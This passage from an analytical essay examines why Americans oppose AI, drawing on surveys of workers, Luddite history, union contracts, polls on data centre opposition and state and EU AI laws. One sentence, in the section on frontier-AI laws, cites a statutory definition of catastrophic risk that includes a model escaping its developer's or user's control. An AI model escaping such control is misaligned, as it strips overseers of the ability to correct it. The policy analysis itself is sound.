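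In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machine*, Baobao Zhang tried to correct such beliefs by telling American workers about automation's past and future effects. The workers came to believe that automation threatened jobs, but their views on trade, immigration and welfare didn't change. Persuading people that machines cause job losses evidently doesn't make them want policies aimed at machines, or even policies that would cushion the losses.

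This history makes it harder to believe that people instinctively hate automation. Hardly anyone could name the companies that made the factory robots of the 1990s, and nobody went on television to promise that the robots would end factory work. In the 2020s, the chief executives of AI companies did make such promises about office work, which supports Krugman's view that the industry taught people to fear its product. But the reaction may also differ because AI threatens people who write for a living, and they are better placed than machinists were to make their complaints heard.

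People's objections also depend on whose job is at stake. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by robots, but when they imagined losing their own jobs, they preferred to be replaced by a robot. Being replaced by another person seems to hurt one's pride more than being replaced by a machine. Onlookers may therefore object more strongly to the technology than the people whose jobs it takes.

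The most useful test varies the terms on which an employer introduces a technology while keeping the technology the same. In *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries in January 2024. They described an imaginary new technology called Alpha and randomly divided the workers into three groups. The first group was told only that their employer would give them Alpha to use. The second was told that they could also give input on how best to use it, and the third that they would get a bonus if it made them more productive. All three groups then judged how Alpha would affect their productivity, pay, control over their work, chances of advancement and job security.

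The bonus improved people's views of the technology, but the promise of input made no significant difference. Some of that improvement was almost automatic, because one of the questions was about pay. Amazon sponsored the survey, though the researchers designed it and ran the analysis independently. The workers were also imagining a job that included the tool. The result suggests that sharing the gains can soften an objection, but a bonus would be less useful to someone who expects Alpha to replace her next year.

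The same survey offers some support for Chiang's thought experiment about Denmark. Workers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which have strong safety nets, were the most positive about automation's effect on their wages and job security. Those in Australia, Britain and the United States were neutral or negative, and Americans were the most pessimistic overall. Workers who felt valued by their employer were also more optimistic. These comparisons are between different people in different places, so they can't prove that safety nets or good employers caused the differences in views.

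Armstrong and colleagues describe an aerospace manufacturer in Ohio that bought a robot and gave it a name to make it more welcome to the staff. Some machinists feared losing the core of their jobs. Others resisted the robot because they found that it kept stopping and that they could load parts faster themselves.

### Which machines the Luddites broke

The original Luddites chose their targets carefully, although people now use "Luddite" for someone who hates technology. The movement began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, among knitters who made stockings on frames that they mostly rented from merchants. The stocking frame was more than two hundred years old, and the knitters' trade depended on it. They complained about wages, payment in goods instead of money, untrained workers, and employers' use of wide frames to knit large sheets of cloth, which were cut up and sewn into cheap stockings that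 soon fell apart.

E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), quotes a newspaper report from December 1811 about a house with six frames. The Luddites broke four and spared the two belonging to masters who had not lowered wages. This is an unusually clean change-of-owner test, because similar machines stood under one roof and the owners' conduct decided which ones survived. Similarly, in a song of the time, the anger of General Ludd, the movement's imaginary leader, was "entirely confined to wide frames" and to those who lowered the old rates of pay.

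The knitters also asked Parliament to regulate the trade. Their bill passed the House of Commons in 1812 but failed in the House of Lords, a few months after Parliament had made frame-breaking punishable by death.

Farther north, Luddites more often objected to the machine itself. In Yorkshire they were croppers, highly skilled men who raised the nap of woollen cloth and cut it smooth with heavy shears. Gig mills and shearing frames let far fewer, less skilled men do that work, and croppers attacked the machines even where the owner was not particularly known for cheating his workers. The machines replaced a skill that croppers had spent years learning, so having an honest employer would not have solved their problem. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used power looms.

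Yet Thompson also records that croppers had earlier been willing to compromise. They suggested that employers bring in the machines gradually and find other work for the displaced men, or that Parliament tax machine-finished cloth at sixpence a yard and spend the money on the unemployed. One threatening letter demanded a law against "all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", meaning the common people. Its writer opposed machines that harmed people, whoever owned them, but not machinery in general.

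The Luddites never got their terms, so nobody can know how many would have been content with them. Soldiers and hangings ended most of the movement by 1813.

### Unions that want terms and unions that want bans

Unions today face the same choice as the croppers. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that lets them use AI if the studio agrees but stops studios from requiring it. Actors won rules on consent and pay for their digital copies. Armstrong and colleagues cite the actors' negotiation as an example of workers having a say in how an employer introduces new technology. In their experiment, promising workers input did not improve their opinions, but an employer can ignore input, unlike a contract that a union can enforce.

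Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts asked for much more. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024 for a contract barring automated and even semi-automated port machinery. The 2025 contract kept out fully automated equipment but let employers add semi-automated cranes if they also hired more workers. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, which would have removed most of the reason to build them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills.

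Unions ask for bans when they see no terms that would leave their members a job. The writers could expect to go on writing alongside AI, whereas a driverless truck leaves no driving job to negotiate over. A ban is also a good opening demand, as the dockworkers' compromise suggests. The unions' different demands therefore don't show that the writers objected to the studios and the dockworkers to the machines.

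When shipping containers began to replace the gangs of men who loaded cargo by hand, the same dockworkers' union took the alternative approach and bargained for a royalty on containers, which employers have paid to its members ever since. Containers still destroyed most of the old work, but the dockworkers who remained became relatively well paid. The royalty answered an objection about money but did nothing for the men who would have been hired in later decades, who had no vote on the deal. People who would have been hired as junior office workers today are in the same position, since unions negotiate for people who already have jobs.

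### Pro-worker AI

Unions bargain over technology that others have already designed. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson want to change what companies design. Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. The three economists call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable.

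Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of technological change, which the claims office can illustrate:

- Labour-augmenting technology lets a clerk process claims faster. The firm may then need fewer clerks unless it gets more claims.
- Capital-augmenting technology improves the equipment the firm already has, such as its servers.
- Automating technology processes the claims itself, like the $50,000 program.
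- Expertise-levelling technology lets a new recruit handle difficult claims that used to take ten years' experience. Recruits gain and the veterans lose their advantage.
- New task-creating technology gives clerks work that nobody did before and that takes new human expertise, such as tracing fraud through patterns that only the program can find.

They argue that only the creation of new tasks is clearly good for workers, because it increases the demand for what people know. The other kinds can help or hurt them.

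Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies build too little pro-worker AI because the incentives of employers and developers don't match workers' interests, early choices about technology are hard to reverse, and a belief in automation for its own sake is widespread. They consider nine kinds of policy to change this, including public investment in health care and education, tax reform, stronger competition enforcement, and a right for workers to own the expertise that companies use to train AI.

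In Winner's terms, they treat AI as a flexible technology that its makers have pointed in one direction. Someone who agrees with them holds a conduct objection, but an unusual one, because changing the owner of an existing program wouldn't satisfy it. The owners would have to build a different program. The same difficulty with redesign weakened the change-of-owner test in the case of the child's chatbot, but here it applies to a whole industry.

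The economist Joshua Gans shares the aim of a more equal economy but was "very much annoyed" by the proposal. He complained in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he didn't know what "pro-worker AI" meant and that, after reading the paper that claims to define it, he wasn't sure anyone did. The claims office shows why it is hard to define. A program that makes each clerk faster helps all ten if the client has more claims to send, but some of them lose their jobs if the client doesn't. The program's design is the same in both cases, so an official who wanted to subsidise pro-worker AI would have to predict the market as well as inspect the software.

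The preference for new tasks also assumes that people will stay better at those tasks than machines. That was fairly safe to assume about looms and spreadsheets, which each did one kind of thing. But AI programs now improve so quickly at so many kinds of office work that next year's version might trace the fraud too, and a firm has to consider that when deciding whether to train its clerks for the new task. If the clerks get only a year or two in the new work, Acemoglu and colleagues' remedy would have to be repeated with each generation of software, and clerks who hoped for a settled trade would still have reason to object to the technology.

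## Whether opposition to data centres is opposition to AI

The backlash against AI has won more over data centres than over any other issue. Office workers seldom get a vote on the software their employer buys, but residents often get one on the data centres where it runs, and they used those votes in 2026. However, a vote against a data centre doesn't show why the voter opposed it.

### What opponents have won

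Heatmap's polls found voters evenly split on a local data centre in August 2025, 71% opposed in May 2026 and 75% opposed that August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition was still 51% in February 2026, so most of the rise came in the spring. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also found 71% opposed in March, including 48% strongly opposed. In the same survey 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and Gallup has never recorded more than 63% against one since it first asked in 2001.

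Maine's legislature passed an 18-month statewide moratorium before New York's pause began in July, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that Mills would have signed it with an exemption for the town of Jay, which lost its mill in 2023 and had already approved a data centre on the site. Texas has also paused permits for large data centres, according to *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The San Francisco pause that Luccioni and LaCroix mention dates from October.

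On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents won all but one, Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Piqua, Urbana and three other communities banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Opponents' one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

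Some of these measures were only advisory, and the towns weren't a random sample of the country, since few places hold such a vote unless a project has already alarmed residents. The 25-megawatt limits also apply regardless of who owns the building or what its computers do, so they would block a large data centre for a public university or a bank as well as one for Meta or OpenAI.

Nobody has a firm figure for the projects that opponents have stopped. Data Center Watch counted 75 in the first quarter of 2026, but that includes delays as well as defeats. Entrepreneur reported a record 20 cancellations in the same quarter. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute published two estimates within three weeks of each other. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) put the value of stalled or blocked projects at more than $100 billion in October, and *The Data Center Backlash is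 Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) put it at $68 billion in November.

### Four motives

People might vote against a data centre because of bills and water, distrust of the company, anger at having no say, or an objection to AI. Blue Rose Research gave people random pairs of concerns and asked which was worse. The table matches each motive to one concern from that survey.

| Motive | What ought to satisfy it | Closest concern in the survey | Picked as the worse of two (%) |
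|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and water | A building that pays its own way and uses little water | Energy use raises utility costs for families nearby | 64 |
| No local say | A public vote or a real hearing | Approval often comes without meaningful input from residents | 58 |
| Objection to AI | No AI data centre anywhere | No long-term jobs to offset the workers AI eliminates | 58 |
| Distrust of the company | A builder that residents trust | Data centres benefit large tech companies more than the community | 53 |

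Utility bills were the most common concern, by a fairly small margin. The second, at 60%, was that tech companies would press local governments to give up public land or farmland, which combines distrust of the companies with the lack of a say. People's concerns are only loosely tied to their motives, because a person can resent lost jobs without opposing AI altogether.

One person can have all four motives. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 adults how far five things had influenced their view of data centres: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and the development of AI. Close to 80% of opponents took all five into account, as did a similar share of supporters. If asked whether their opposition is about AI or water, many people would therefore say both.

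Polls measure the wish for a say worse than any other motive, but it is easy to see in particular towns. Goldman's *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (2026) reports that the local government in Saline Township, Michigan, voted down a 21-million-square-foot data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, and that construction began weeks later. The Fulcrum's *Red states, blue states, same fight* (2026) describes secret deals and a wave of campaigns to recall local officials. Some of that anger is at politicians, not at companies or AI. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, who thought rural Texans had noticed that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres.

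In keeping with this motive, a Wisconsin community now requires voters to approve any development that costs more than $450 million, whether or not it is a data centre. Conversely, the town of Jay had agreed to its data centre but nearly lost it to a statewide ban.

### What cleaner power changes

Blue Rose also asked people whether they would support an AI data centre near their community. If it ran mainly on wind or solar power, 53% would support it and 28% would oppose it, a net score of +25. If it ran mainly on coal or gas, 31% would support it and 47% would oppose it, a net score of −16.

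Both versions of the question describe the same computers and AI, and both use the words "AI data center". Someone who thinks AI shouldn't exist has no reason to support a data centre because it runs on solar power. So the 41-point difference seems to reflect a nuisance objection, which is an objection to what a building does to its neighbours and would apply equally to a cement works with the same smoke and power demand. Under the change-of-owner test, this is a conduct objection, because the company chooses its power source.

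Other polls also find that support for data centres depends on the terms on which they are built. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues presented people with the case for building more data centres, followed by one of two replies. The reply that building should go ahead with protection for consumers and the environment had a net score of +44, compared with +4 for the reply that the country should slow or stop construction. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) reviews earlier research and also concludes that the public accepts data centres conditionally.

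But many people still oppose data centres offered on good terms. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, asked about data centres in people's own state that would use no water and pass no electricity costs on to customers, and 43% supported them while 41% opposed them. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 38% would still have kept out a data centre that came with safety rules. These figures set a rough upper limit on how many people object to AI itself, because some of the remaining opponents mind the noise or the loss of farmland. The Blue Rose answers probably understate opposition in late 2026, since Blue Rose published them in March, before most of the rise that Heatmap recorded.

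Poll respondents are also asked to assume that the company will keep its promise, but residents don't have to. After travelling to towns with data centre fights, Jasmine Sun wondered in *No data centers in my backyard* whether the technical content of the deals mostly didn't matter because people didn't believe it. Microsoft has promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising household prices, and Anthropic has made a similar pledge. A resident who thinks both companies are lying will oppose a clean, quiet data centre just as firmly as a dirty one. She objects to the company, but a poll about power sources would count her as an opponent whom no terms can satisfy.

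### Mistaken about the bills

In *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, Kiran Garimella (2026), a researcher who has studied data centres for about a year, says there is no good evidence that they raised electricity prices significantly up to 2024. Since higher bills are the main practical complaint, he reasons that the real anger must come from something else.

That doesn't follow, because people can be angry about something that isn't true. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reports that more than half of the respondents to its poll held data centres largely responsible for rising electricity prices. Evidence that stops in 2024 also misses most of the current building boom.

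Masley starts from the same weak evidence and reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks people oppose data centres because of what they have read about them. One widely repeated claim was that data centres had raised electricity bills by 267%. The number came from the wholesale price at a single point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed, and did not measure household bills. He argues that, after several years of such stories, people reacted when they saw data centres arriving in their own counties. He admits that this explanation suits him, because he has spent a long time correcting those stories.

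Masley's best evidence is that most opponents of data centres don't mention AI when asked for their reasons. When Gallup asked them in April to answer in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, with 18% each naming water and energy. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs. Masley estimates from Gallup's categories that between 14% and 27% mentioned AI, depending on how much two of the categories overlap.

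People don't always give their main reason, though. Zoning boards can refuse a building over noise, water or traffic, but hardly ever over dislike of AI, so anyone who has followed a local fight will have learned which arguments count. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans for the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), the expected effect on a community's quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor in predicting support. But "quality of life" can cover almost anything, and a person's feelings about AI could easily affect their answer.

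### Warehouses and other neighbours

Comparing attitudes to data centres with attitudes to other large buildings is a better test of whether people are opposing AI than asking for their reasons. The November 2025 Salata survey scored projects from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Warehouses scored 0.61, car factories 0.57, data centres 0.51 and petrochemical plants 0.37. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that Americans judged data centres much as they judge any big industrial project.

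By August 2026 that was no longer true. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports a survey of 2,007 adults that the polling firm Public First ran with a think tank. Warehouses had a net score of +21, power plants and other electric infrastructure +2, and data centres −20, the lowest of ten kinds of development. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner cited Heatmap polling in which people would rather live near a coal plant than a data centre. Warehouses can be ugly and busy too, so people can't be objecting to the bulk of the building.

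Masley uses warehouses to argue against the idea that opponents of data centres are trying to hurt big tech. Blocking a warehouse would directly hurt Amazon, the obvious company behind one, yet people welcome warehouses and most of them like Amazon. He is right that hardly anyone seems to be attacking Amazon through its buildings. But people can like buying from a company and still distrust it as a neighbour. When Blue Rose asked whom people trusted more to protect communities from the effects of data centres, they picked big tech companies 26% of the time and oil and gas companies 49%. In the USC survey, most people did not trust big tech at all on this subject.

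Cole's experiment examined distrust more closely by randomly assigning 809 adults to imagine a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill within ten miles of their home, and asking them who would benefit and what sort of company was behind it. Respondents saw data centre developers as the most willing to break promises and hurt the community, and warehouse builders as the least. A third of those who imagined a warehouse mentioned jobs unprompted, always favourably. Of those who imagined a data centre, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of these were sceptical.

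The experiment doesn't quite support the institute's conclusion that people who judge a data centre are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". It included no data centre used for something other than AI, and warehouses differ from data centres in jobs and power use as well as in their link to AI. People also expected data centres to benefit the country almost as much as nuclear plants would, which would be odd if they opposed the technology itself. They expected the least benefit for their own town, which is an ordinary reason to oppose a building, whatever one thinks of AI.

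### The same building without AI

The ITIF survey came closest to isolating AI, by asking people whether the United States should build more data centres for different purposes.

| Build more of this in America? | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42 | 24 | +18 |
| Data centres for storing government data | 37 | 26 | +11 |
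| Offices for a new AI laboratory of an American tech company | 34 | 29 | +5 |
| Data centres for training AI models | 31 | 33 | −2 |

The net score is 20 points lower for a data centre that trains AI than for one that serves banks and streaming sites. The drop is 26 points among people who planned to vote Democratic and 13 among Republicans. If the effect is as large for data centres near people's homes, it would account for about half of the 41-point gap between a warehouse and a data centre.

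Masley found a similar difference between "AI" and "traditional" data centres in another poll, and noted that people may dislike AI or may know that AI data centres are far bigger and use more power. The laboratory result helps a little to separate these explanations, because an office full of researchers uses no unusual amount of water. It still scored below an ordinary office complex in people's own area, which had +10. That seems to be a modest sign of objection to AI or its makers, but the survey can't separate the two because the question mentioned a tech company. ITIF wants more data centres built, but its figures hardly help its case.

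However, the Annenberg survey found that local opposition to data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months while views of AI's effect on the country stayed the same. Opposition was also nearly identical among people who hadn't used AI in the past month (64%) and frequent users (60%), although frequent users are much more hopeful about AI. If people opposed data centres because they opposed AI, one would expect a larger gap between these groups.

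In December 2025, however, Russell and colleagues found that people with a favourable view of AI supported a local data centre by 52% to 21%, compared with 36% to 32% overall. Both results could be right, because using AI isn't the same as approving of it. Or opposition may have spread since then to people who like AI, which would fit a growing fear of the buildings better than a growing fear of AI.

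A steady dislike of AI can still produce rising opposition to data centres if people gradually learn what the buildings are for and that opposition can stop them. In December most Americans had heard little or nothing about data centre construction. The Annenberg result therefore counts against the idea that new alarm about AI drove the rise, but existing alarm may still have driven it.

### The one vote people have

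Garimella thinks that is what happened. For twenty years, he argues, technology companies changed people's lives without asking, and people had no institution through which to object. Now the companies need land, zoning changes and permits, which local people control. In Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), the law professor Aziz Huq reads the November elections similarly, as a sign that voters angry at a headlong rush into AI are turning to states and towns because federal action is blocked. On this account, a voter in Piqua who objects to a data centre's water use may really be objecting to AI, and an offer of solar panels would not address that objection.

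If people were using data centres as a substitute for a vote on AI, they should object to them everywhere. Garimella says they do, because opposition is about as high among people who don't live near a data centre as among those who do. But the polls mostly ask about a building near the respondent's home, so even people who live far from any data centre are answering about one nearby. Heatmap's finding that cities and rural areas are about equally opposed has the same limitation.

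Polls conflict on whether Americans oppose data centres nationally. In mid-2026 America Is All In (2026) reported that 43% supported and 34% opposed building them in the United States, while 35% supported and 44% opposed building them in their own community. This "not in my back yard" pattern doesn't fit Garimella's theory. But Change Research found that most voters also opposed building them nationally, and Heatmap found majority support for a national moratorium. A moratorium is only a pause, so someone who wants electricity rules in place first could support one without objecting to AI.

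Some people do connect their opposition to data centres with AI. Spotlight PA (2026) found concerns ranging from light pollution to existential fears about AI, sometimes within one local fight. *The People Have Spoken* (2026), by Food &amp; Water Watch, a leading campaign group, puts the damage to communities alongside "what unregulated AI is doing to society". In a survey of 6,872 registered voters reported by Fortune (2026), 67% cited rising energy bills as a reason to oppose construction, and 59% cited the belief that the gains from AI would go mostly to corporations.

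People's objections to a nuisance are also hard to separate from their views of its purpose, since they put up with more noise from a hospital than from a nightclub. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan politician, described data centres to Sun as huge buzzing warehouses that drain the power supply and threaten the water so that someone else can "ask meaningless questions and queries to your ChatGPT". A resident who agrees with him is complaining about water, but she might have accepted the same water use for something she valued. Her objection to AI makes her less tolerant of the nuisance. It would show up in a poll as concern about water, and Masley's count of people who mention AI would miss it.

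In their June survey, the Virginia researchers asked the 2,642 people who didn't support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate for every resident would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would need more than $1 million. Those who named a modest sum can't object very firmly to AI, since the rebate wouldn't change the AI. The 22% may well include people who object on principle, or who think the building would ruin their home.

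Even $10,000 is a lot if the only issue is the electricity bill. A household whose bill rose by $20 a month would take more than 40 years to lose that much. But people lose nothing by naming a large sum in a survey, and some will have treated the question as the start of a negotiation. Companies have offered money to real towns through grants and community funds. According to Garimella's summary of Sun's reporting, residents took the size of the offers as a sign of a catch.

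## Which laws follow from each reading

Residents who distrust a company's offer of money may still trust a promise that a court can enforce. But a law will satisfy them only if it addresses their objection. The table lists the main remedies and the objection each one addresses.

| Remedy | Objection it answers | What it does | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits for harm or deception | Conduct | Makes the company pay | The same product from a more careful company |
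| Audits and disclosure | Conduct | Lets outsiders check what the company does | Harm that the company does openly |
| Notices of layoffs due to AI | Conduct | Makes employers give their reasons | The lost jobs |
| Taxes on AI profits | Conduct | Shares the gains | The loss of the work itself |
| Competition law and public ownership | Conduct | Changes who owns the system | What the system does |
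| Bans on particular uses | Technology | Stops everyone from using AI for one purpose | Companies' behaviour in every other use |
| Licensing | Technology | Keeps a system off the market until officials approve it | Conduct that the licence doesn't mention |
| Computing thresholds | Technology | Set duties for any model above a certain size | Smaller models |
| Pauses | Technology | Stop new systems or buildings for a time | Systems already in use |

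Two of these remedies hardly exist yet. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require major companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled, because of AI. The bill would cover vacancies that Challenger's count of announced layoffs misses, but employers would still decide whether to blame AI. As for public ownership, the California Legislature (2025) planned a public cloud computing platform called CalCompute for AI research. It would give researchers an alternative to renting computers from big technology companies, but it wouldn't provide a publicly owned chatbot.

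Most real laws don't fit neatly into one row, because every law specifies both whom it covers and what they must do, and those two parts can address different objections.

### Three states and the largest developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the industry's name for the most capable ones. These laws are only partly company-based. A company-based rule applies to a firm because of its size or activity, whatever model it runs. The first condition in California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is model-based, meaning that it depends on a property of the model. The law covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those used in any later fine-tuning. Every developer above that line must publish some basic facts about each new model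 and report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

The heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue. A firm that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. A well-funded laboratory with revenue below that threshold is exempt from these duties, even if its model is just as large.

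New York's RAISE Act originally defined a "large" developer by computing, but an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also register with the state, name certain owners and help pay for the office that supervises them. A firm has to file again when it changes hands, but the new owner has the same duties as the old one.

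Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It copies most of these duties and adds a yearly outside audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) called the first such requirement in the United States. The audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They may be less reassuring than they sound, because a firm with a weak plan can pass by following it. The auditors check whether a firm complies with its own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explained.

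All three laws deal with a narrow kind of harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, found that New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. A teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, nor would a lost job, a copied song or a higher electricity bill.

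So the laws put duties on companies but address a danger that people would fear from AI no matter who controlled it. They give someone who fears the systems reports and plans, but they offer someone who mainly resents the companies little beyond a ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and, in two of the three states, protection for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, said in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risk. It added that each of the three leading developers had dropped or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the previous two years.

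### Why regulate the firm

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the best-known argument for company-based rules. It proposes that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold, for example $1 billion. The paper compares AI with banking, where regulators supervise the whole bank because its products can turn risky overnight if something goes wrong inside it. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

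Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to model-based rules is that computing power is a poor guide to danger. The 10²⁶ threshold was based on the assumption that a model's ability depends mostly on the computing used to train it. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got better results by spending longer on each question after training. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Dozens of small models working as a team could also be dangerous even if each fell below the threshold.

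What counts towards the total is also unclear. A developer may use one model to write practice material for another, or restart a training run that crashed halfway. If states count these cases differently, the law could cover a model in one state but not in another, and developers would have a reason to stop just below the threshold. Basing the law on dangerous abilities instead would not help, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

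A regulator that supervised the whole firm could deal with some risks that a rule about models wouldn't, because they don't come from the properties of any model. For example, a foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system.

Some of this criticism is now dated, since SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. But the threshold still seems to cover an odd set of models. CSIS reported that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. All three came out in 2025, and developers have released far more capable models since. Developers seldom publish their training figures, though, so several newer models may exceed the threshold without appearing in that count. Caputo (2025) anticipated this weakness,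 writing that computing thresholds let regulators follow the big companies without burdening users, but rely on a trend that seemed to be ending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate firms rather than models because firms change more slowly, and none of their reasoning depends on companies being greedy or dishonest. Their sample wording covers any "individual or entity" that spends enough, so a charity with the same budget would have the same duties as OpenAI. Someone who would fear these systems under any owner can therefore support a company-based rule, and a lawmaker who votes for one isn't necessarily siding with those who blame the companies.

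The approach works only while few organisations can build the most dangerous systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten. If the cost fell far enough for thousands of groups to build such systems, a spending threshold would miss most of them.

### Rules about uses

A use-based rule is a duty or ban that applies to a particular use of AI, such as hiring. The clearest examples are the bans in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use AI to build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. A state school that used AI to monitor its pupils' moods would break the law just as a private one would, so these bans pass the change-of-owner test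 as answers to a technology objection.

Another of the Act's bans depends on who is using the system. It stops the police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person. This ban suits people who share Klein's worry about governments better than those who mainly distrust technology companies.

Colorado's new AI law regulates uses of AI and applies to everybody, but it mostly answers an objection to companies' conduct. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI Act, which would have regulated "high-risk" systems but had not yet taken effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public benefits. It doesn't distinguish between software from giant companies and software from start-ups.

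From January 2027, a landlord who uses such software must tell applicants about it. A landlord who rejects an applicant has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can correct wrong personal information and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overrule the software and may not simply accept its output.

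These fairer terms would help an applicant who thinks the program mixed her up with someone else. But an applicant who thinks no machine should judge her still has no way to keep the machine out, since a person steps in only after the refusal. In the Rutgers survey, about half of Americans wanted AI kept out of decisions like these altogether, so the law stops well short of what many people say they want.

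The new law is also weaker than the old one because it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)). Luccioni and LaCroix praise Colorado's law as a well-targeted attempt to reduce discrimination in hiring, but that describes the repealed version better than the one due to take effect. Even the new law may take effect late, because Elon Musk's xAI is challenging it in court (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

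Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based laws burden far more people than company-based ones. Their example was a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments and risk plans from firms that used AI in "consequential" decisions. An employer might have had to write both if he advertised a job on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, or if he asked a chatbot to help draft the job description. They describe this employer as a small business, which seems inconsistent with their statement that the bill exempted small businesses from the duties on users, but a medium-sized firm could still have faced these requirements.

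A use-based law needn't be as sweeping as the Texas bill. Colorado's legislators wrote a better definition, which leaves out advertising, spell-checkers, calculators, and tools that only draft or summarise for a human reader. Lawyers can still dispute each exception.

A few invented cases help show how the tests differ. The European column assumes that the developer offers its model in the EU, where the strictest duties for models begin at 10²⁵ operations.

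| Who | Full duties under SB 53 and RAISE | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test | EU's strictest duties for models | Colorado's new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company with $20 billion in revenue that spends $10 billion on AI research and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for the decisions it covers |
| A new laboratory that spent $2 billion on an equally large model and has almost no revenue | No | Yes | Yes | Only for the decisions it covers |
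| A public consortium that spent $100 million on a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations | No | No | Yes | Only for the decisions it covers |
| A hobbyist who runs a downloaded companion chatbot for the neighbours' children | No | No | No | No |
| A landlord who ranks applicants with a small scoring program | No | No | No | Yes |

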